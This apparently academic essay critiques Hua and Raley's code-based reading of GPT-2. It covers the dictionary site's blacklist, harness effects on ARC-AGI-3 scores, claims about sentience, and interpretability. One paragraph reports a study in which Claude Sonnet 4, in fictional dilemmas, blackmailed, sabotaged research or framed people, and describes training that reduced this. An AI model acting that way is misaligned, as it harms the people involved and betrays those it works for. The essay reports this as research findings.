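Hua and Raley conclude that the site exposes GPT-2 as "a mere function returning four pieces of structured lexicographic data", and they use this to argue against the idea that the model is sentient. By their own account, however, GPT-2 returns one string and `datasets.py` divides it into four. Ordinary GPT-2 would not be expected to produce Dimson's markers, and without them the pattern would match nothing, so the site depends as much on the fine-tuned weights as on the ancillary code.

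Dimson's README, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *This Word Does Not Exist*, lists two sets of weights, one for going from a word to a definition and another for the reverse. GPT-2 can only continue a text, so a model trained to put the word first can't easily work backwards from a definition. Dimson therefore trained a second model.

Hua and Raley also start their account by mistakenly saying that the words on the public site came from a model trained on Urban Dictionary. Dimson told Digital Trends, in *This A.I. makes up gibberish words and definitions that sound astonishingly real*, that the training set was the dictionary Apple supplies with its Macs. His README does include code for extracting entries from both sources, but when the site came out he described the Urban Dictionary model as a separate, unreleased project for slang.

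Hua and Raley could have noticed a problem from the code they print. The Urban Dictionary record has no field for the part of speech, but the model labelled "cochiadiography" a noun. The difference matters to a cultural reading of the site, because lexicographers editing a dictionary and anonymous users compiling slang have very different ideas of what a word is.

### What the blacklist is for

Hua and Raley make a larger mistake about the site's "blacklist", a file of 5,763,399 words and phrases. They take it for a filter against hate speech, like the profanity list in *AI Dungeon* but far more elaborate. The list begins with "killing and scalping", which might well belong in such a filter, but goes on to "more complex" and "and guards". They wonder what taboo the last two could refer to, and suggest that "and guards" may have come from an Urban Dictionary entry that also mentioned the Holocaust.

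There is a much simpler explanation. The site is supposed to invent words, so it needs a list of words that already exist. Hua and Raley's own footnote points to this, because it shows the code using the blacklist to give the model a score for "creative words". It also gives a score for "nonconforming" output:

creative words = 1 − (blacklisted words ÷ outputs that fit the pattern)

nonconforming = outputs that fail the pattern ÷ all outputs

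Suppose the model generates 100 entries, of which 20 don't fit the pattern. The score for nonconforming output is 20/100, or 0.20. If 12 of the other 80 entries are for words on the blacklist, the score for creative words is 1 − 12/80, or 0.85. This makes sense if the 12 are existing words, since a model that repeats the dictionary isn't being creative. It would be a strange name for the share of words that are not hate speech. (The code divides by at least 1, to avoid dividing by zero. A model that never produced a usable entry would therefore get a perfect score for creativity.)

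The first illustration in their article also offers a clue, since it shows "deep learning code" entered on the site and labelled "a word that probably exists". The application must therefore have some way of recognising existing expressions, most obviously a list of them.

The printed entries also look like pieces of an encyclopedia. Some contain "@-@", the way hyphens are written in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles for training and testing language models. Hugging Face's *wikitext 2 raw v1 forbidden titles*, a list of article titles from that collection, includes "WASP @-@ 44". Other entries contain pairs of equals signs, which WikiText uses around headings. Cutting such articles into runs of one, two or three words would produce entries such as "more complex" and "and guards".

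When the site came out, Dimson confirmed to users that the list was there to reject real words. He said that he had built it from the text of Wikipedia and that it still missed many rare words. It had about 600,000 items then, so the file that Hua and Raley read was probably a later and much larger version. It is an inference that the two lists had the same purpose, but the README mentions only one blacklist, and the evidence in the article also supports the inference.

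This also clears up two of Hua and Raley's historical puzzles. They ask what happened in Malta in February 1960, and they connect "levin" and "1861" with a letter that Levin Tilmon wrote to Abraham Lincoln about the Union forces. But the printed list has no space between "for malta in" and "february 1960", or between "levin" and "1861 census", which suggests that these are separate entries that happen to be adjacent. Hua and Raley say the program loads the list as a set, and Python does not keep the items of a set in any meaningful order. There was probably no event in Malta to find, and the 1861 entry concerned a census.

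Hua and Raley found that the model had generated "bastardistic" and that the site's blacklist had let it through. A list of existing words should let it through, since "bastardistic" is not an established word, but they took this as proof that the filter was arbitrary. The same list would reject many familiar insults because they are already in use, while a newly invented insult would pass. Nor could the list have screened the definitions, because it contains more than five million common words and phrases, and hardly any definition would have avoided them all.

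Ancillary code had drawn Hua and Raley because it is close to ordinary language, but that closeness misled them here. "Blacklist" suggests something forbidden, and they had just been reading a profanity filter, so they looked for taboos in a list of phrases from Wikipedia. The calculation in their footnote was a better guide to what the file did than the file's name.

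## What the method can and cannot show

Hua and Raley use their readings to argue more broadly that interfaces determine how a language model behaves for its users, that the model's code counts against the idea that it is sentient, and that ordinary users can direct such systems through open code. Their misreading of the blacklist doesn't settle whether these claims are true, and the models of 2026 are better tests of them than GPT-2 was.

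### How much the interface determines

According to Hua and Raley, what users experience as GPT-2's behaviour comes from its "myriad interfaces rather than its internal predictive logic engine". They say the model itself only generates text.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the organisation ARC Prize uses to test AI models. The games have no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. People can solve all of them. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The model was the same both times, but the harness was different. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model. It controls which tools the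 model can use and what carries over from one request to the next, so it is ancillary code in Hua and Raley's sense.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and shortens long conversations so the model can keep using them. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this makes such a difference, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Before each move, the model generates reasoning that users don't see. The official harness threw this reasoning away after every move, so the model had a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning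 and had the system summarise old messages instead of dropping them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

OpenAI's interactive program for GPT-2 and *AI Dungeon* differed in much the same way, so Hua and Raley were right to look for important behaviour in ordinary code. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the harness affected the model's score more than reasoning effort did. Across six levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapted one.

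But the model matters just as clearly. On the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. There is also no single correct way to divide the credit between the model and the harness. Going from Sol on the standard harness (13.3%) to GPT-6 Astra on the adapted one (99.9%) is a gain of 86.6 points. The harness accounts for 25 of those points if we change it first, and 37.2 if we change the model first. These figures are rough because the two models played different sets of games. The adapted harness also works partly because OpenAI trains its models to reason with their earlier reasoning still available.

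A stronger objection comes from experiments that changed only a model's training, so a critic who read the program used to test it would have found no difference before and after. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on dilemmas the users faced, cut it to about zero.

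This study still gives Hua and Raley some support. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, and a name in a prompt is the kind of detail that ancillary code supplies.

It helps to write the whole system as a formula. Let h be everything that has happened so far, f the code that prepares the model's input, M the model with weights w, and g the code that handles its output. The user then receives

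g(M_w(f(h)))

The adapted harness changes f, and the profanity filter in *AI Dungeon* is part of g. Kutasov and colleagues changed w. A critic can read f and g in the source files and can often predict how changing either will affect the text that passes through it. But the critic can't tell from f or g what the model will generate from a given input.

Hua and Raley could reply that they never denied this. They grant that improving a model depends on its architecture and training data, and they call ancillary code a "no less meaningful" way to direct the model. This position is reasonable but weaker than the claim that behaviour comes from interfaces rather than from the model. The stronger claim seems plausible only because the term "text generation" is so broad. It covers both writing a blackmail letter and refusing to write one, which most people would call different behaviours.

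Reading the code for the final stage of training wouldn't be enough either. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that models given identical fine-tuning could still adopt different values, depending on the documents used in an earlier stage of training.

### What four fields can show about sentience

In the final version of their article, Hua and Raley mention a Google engineer's claim that the company's conversational model was sentient. They wanted to "empirically rebut the fantasy of model sentience" and relied on *This Word Does Not Exist*, whose code returns the four parts of a dictionary entry.

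We can't tell from the form of an output what kind of thing produced it. Suppose Thomas Dimson, who built the site, had used a lexicographer instead of GPT-2. For each request, the lexicographer would type an invented word and the rest of its entry, with the usual markers between the parts. The code would divide this text into the same four fields. It would be treating a sentient person as a function that returns lexicographic data, and nobody could tell from the fields that a person had written the entry.

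The interface is poor evidence for or against GPT-2's sentience. Many theories of consciousness concern what happens inside a system, and some require feedback, in which later stages of processing affect earlier ones. When GPT-2 computes its scores for the next token, numbers pass through its layers in one direction. The loop that feeds its output back to it is in `sample.py`. Whether GPT-2 has feedback therefore depends partly on whether `sample.py` belongs to the model, a question that Hua and Raley leave open. The core code is far more relevant to such a theory than the dictionary website is, but a critic would still need a reason to accept the theory.

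Hua and Raley's argument works better as a criticism of people's reasons for believing that models are sentient. They note that ChatGPT's ability to remember earlier exchanges had revived talk of living machines, although its input and output had the same structure as GPT-2's. Resending the earlier text is enough to produce such a memory, so the memory alone is not evidence of a mind that persists between messages. They also suggest that people might have reacted less feverishly to ChatGPT if they had seen it primarily as an application. Their argument addresses memory as a reason for the belief, but not fluency, which comes from the model's weights.

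The same kind of reading is useful against inflated claims about ability. The Next Web reports that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn anything people can) based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize published the 62.7% score alongside it, explained how the two harnesses differed, and said it was not claiming the model was AGI. A reader who knows this can ask what each number measures. But The Next Web's headline makes the opposite mistake by crediting the harness and not the model. A harness can't play a game without a model, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% with similar settings.

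### Who can direct a model

GPT-2 was a favourable case for the claim that ordinary users can direct a model, because OpenAI had published its code and weights. OpenAI offers its successor, GPT-6.2, through ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and an API, which lets other programs send requests to the company's servers (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The model did not support fine-tuning at its launch in November, according to a Chinese technology review, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026).

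Hua and Raley imagined a future scholar who has GPT-2's code but can't run the model because the weights are missing. Critics of GPT-6.2 can run the model as often as they can pay for, but they can't inspect its code or weights. They can still test it from outside. The editors' *Introduction* to the special issue describes how Lai-Tze Fan, in a study of the gendered design of Amazon's Alexa, developed methods for testing code that the company does not publish.

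Developers can also write new ancillary code for a closed model. Strands Agents reported a score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and its own open-source harness, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. The comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games, but it suggests that people outside the leading companies can still change a great deal without altering the weights.

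However, some of the code around the model has moved to the companies' servers. In *AI Dungeon*, a player could read the whole story that went to GPT-2 and rewrite the model's part of it. The adapted harness for GPT-6 Astra returns a reasoning state to the model that ARC Prize itself can't see. According to OpenAI, a developer only has to send the identifier of the previous response, and the API retains the reasoning automatically. The developer can decide whether to keep this material but can't read it or correct it, as a player could with "alter". The software that manages it has the same function as ancillary code, but it doesn't fit Hua and Raley's definition because ordinary developers can't replace it.

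Open-weight models, which anyone can download, restore much of what GPT-2 offered. The best of them are some months behind the leading closed models, but people can fine-tune them and keep a copy that no company can alter. The ARC Prize competitions also show what outsiders can build. Faisal reports that the 2026 winners are all open source and can run offline. One of them scored 72.56% in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, but Tufa Labs built it for that contest, whereas GPT-6.2 is a general model.

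Such developers are probably not "ordinary users". Hua and Raley use the phrase loosely enough to include both a player who types "revert" in a game and the programmer who wrote the command. The player can only choose among the controls the programmer provided. The programmer has more power but depends on whoever trained the model, which may be a company that has decided in advance what the model will refuse to do.

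People can also direct a model through its training data. Raley and Rhee (2023), in *Critical AI*, describe *Not the Only One*, a talking sculpture by the artist Stephanie Dinkins. Dinkins trained it on a small collection of oral histories from herself and two relatives. A filter or menu could not have added her family's memories to GPT-2. The project gives an individual much more control than *AI Dungeon* gave its players because the individual chooses what the model learns from.

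This affects what critics should ask companies and governments to publish. The *Introduction*'s editors belong to a laboratory whose Sunshine Source Force group campaigns for the release of code that governs people's lives, such as predictive policing software. If that software contains a trained model, the source code alone won't show why it flags a particular street. Hua and Raley's argument about missing weights implies that the campaigners would also need the weights, or at least permission to test the system.

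### What Hua and Raley set aside

Nobody wrote the weights, the numbers inside a trained model, but researchers in the field of interpretability study them directly to try to explain how they produce the model's output. Hua and Raley call the field's problems crucial in a footnote but leave them outside their article. In another footnote, they mention Ecco, a tool that displays which parts of the input influenced GPT-2 and which of its neurons were active.

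A neuron in a language model is a number that the model computes partway through processing a text, and its value changes with the text. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 main layers, or 36,864 in all. The program computes all of them with a single line of `model.py`, which it runs once for each layer. If GPT-2 has one neuron that responds to legal language and another that responds to French, the same line produces both. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher has to run the model on many texts and see which of them give the neuron a high value.

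The results can be hard to interpret, because the texts that give one neuron a high value may have nothing obvious in common. Someone who knows what each neuron does also does not necessarily know what thousands of them do together. But no one could find out what even a single neuron responds to by studying the source files.

Jenna Burrell's warning about imposing human reasons on statistical results also applies here, since "responds to French" is a human description. Researchers can test this description by changing the neuron's value. If the neuron represents French, the change should make the model more or less likely to continue in French. A reader who proposes a meaning for a line of code often has no comparable test, although the surrounding code can sometimes provide one, as with the blacklist.

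David Berry's article in the same special issue, *Tracing "Toxicity" Through Code*, connects the two kinds of reading more directly. As the *Introduction* summarises it, Berry takes the concepts of explainability and interpretability from computer science and asks how critical code studies can use them. He follows the traces of a concept through the layers of a program's source code, whereas Hua and Raley follow a piece of output from file to file. Hua and Raley mention in a footnote that the dictionary site also uses its blacklist to measure creativity, but they read the list as a filter for hate speech. Following the idea of a blacklist through the code would have meant explaining how one list could serve both purposes. Berry's approach is also limited, because if a program gets its toxicity score from a trained model, the source code will show what the programmers do with the score but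 not why a particular comment received it.

The editors place both articles among the "new directions" in their field, and Raley and Rhee cite Hua and Raley's, then forthcoming, as an example of critics working from inside the techniques of machine learning. They say critical AI needs technical literacy to understand things like function calls and repositories, sociocultural literacy to analyse AI's relation to capital and to the people who manage it, and historical literacy to know where the technology came from. Hua and Raley's reading of GPT-2 mostly uses technical literacy. Its discussion of history contains technical mistakes, as with the supposed event in Malta.

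Raley and Rhee also argue that training data, input and output have become so entangled that it is essentially impossible to decide who is responsible for a model's language. Hua and Raley's work suggests that this is too pessimistic. In *AI Dungeon*, they could trace a row of asterisks hiding a swear word to a particular function and a list that somebody had chosen, so they could say who had hidden the word. They couldn't have found out from the code which training texts led GPT-2 to produce it.

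At the end of their essay, Raley and Rhee ask what research problem could suit literary scholars better than interpretability, and call for work that connects it with the humanities' long experience of interpretation. Raley's article with Hua, published the same year, leaves interpretability out. GPT-2 would be a convenient place to begin, because its weights are public and it is far smaller than the leading models.
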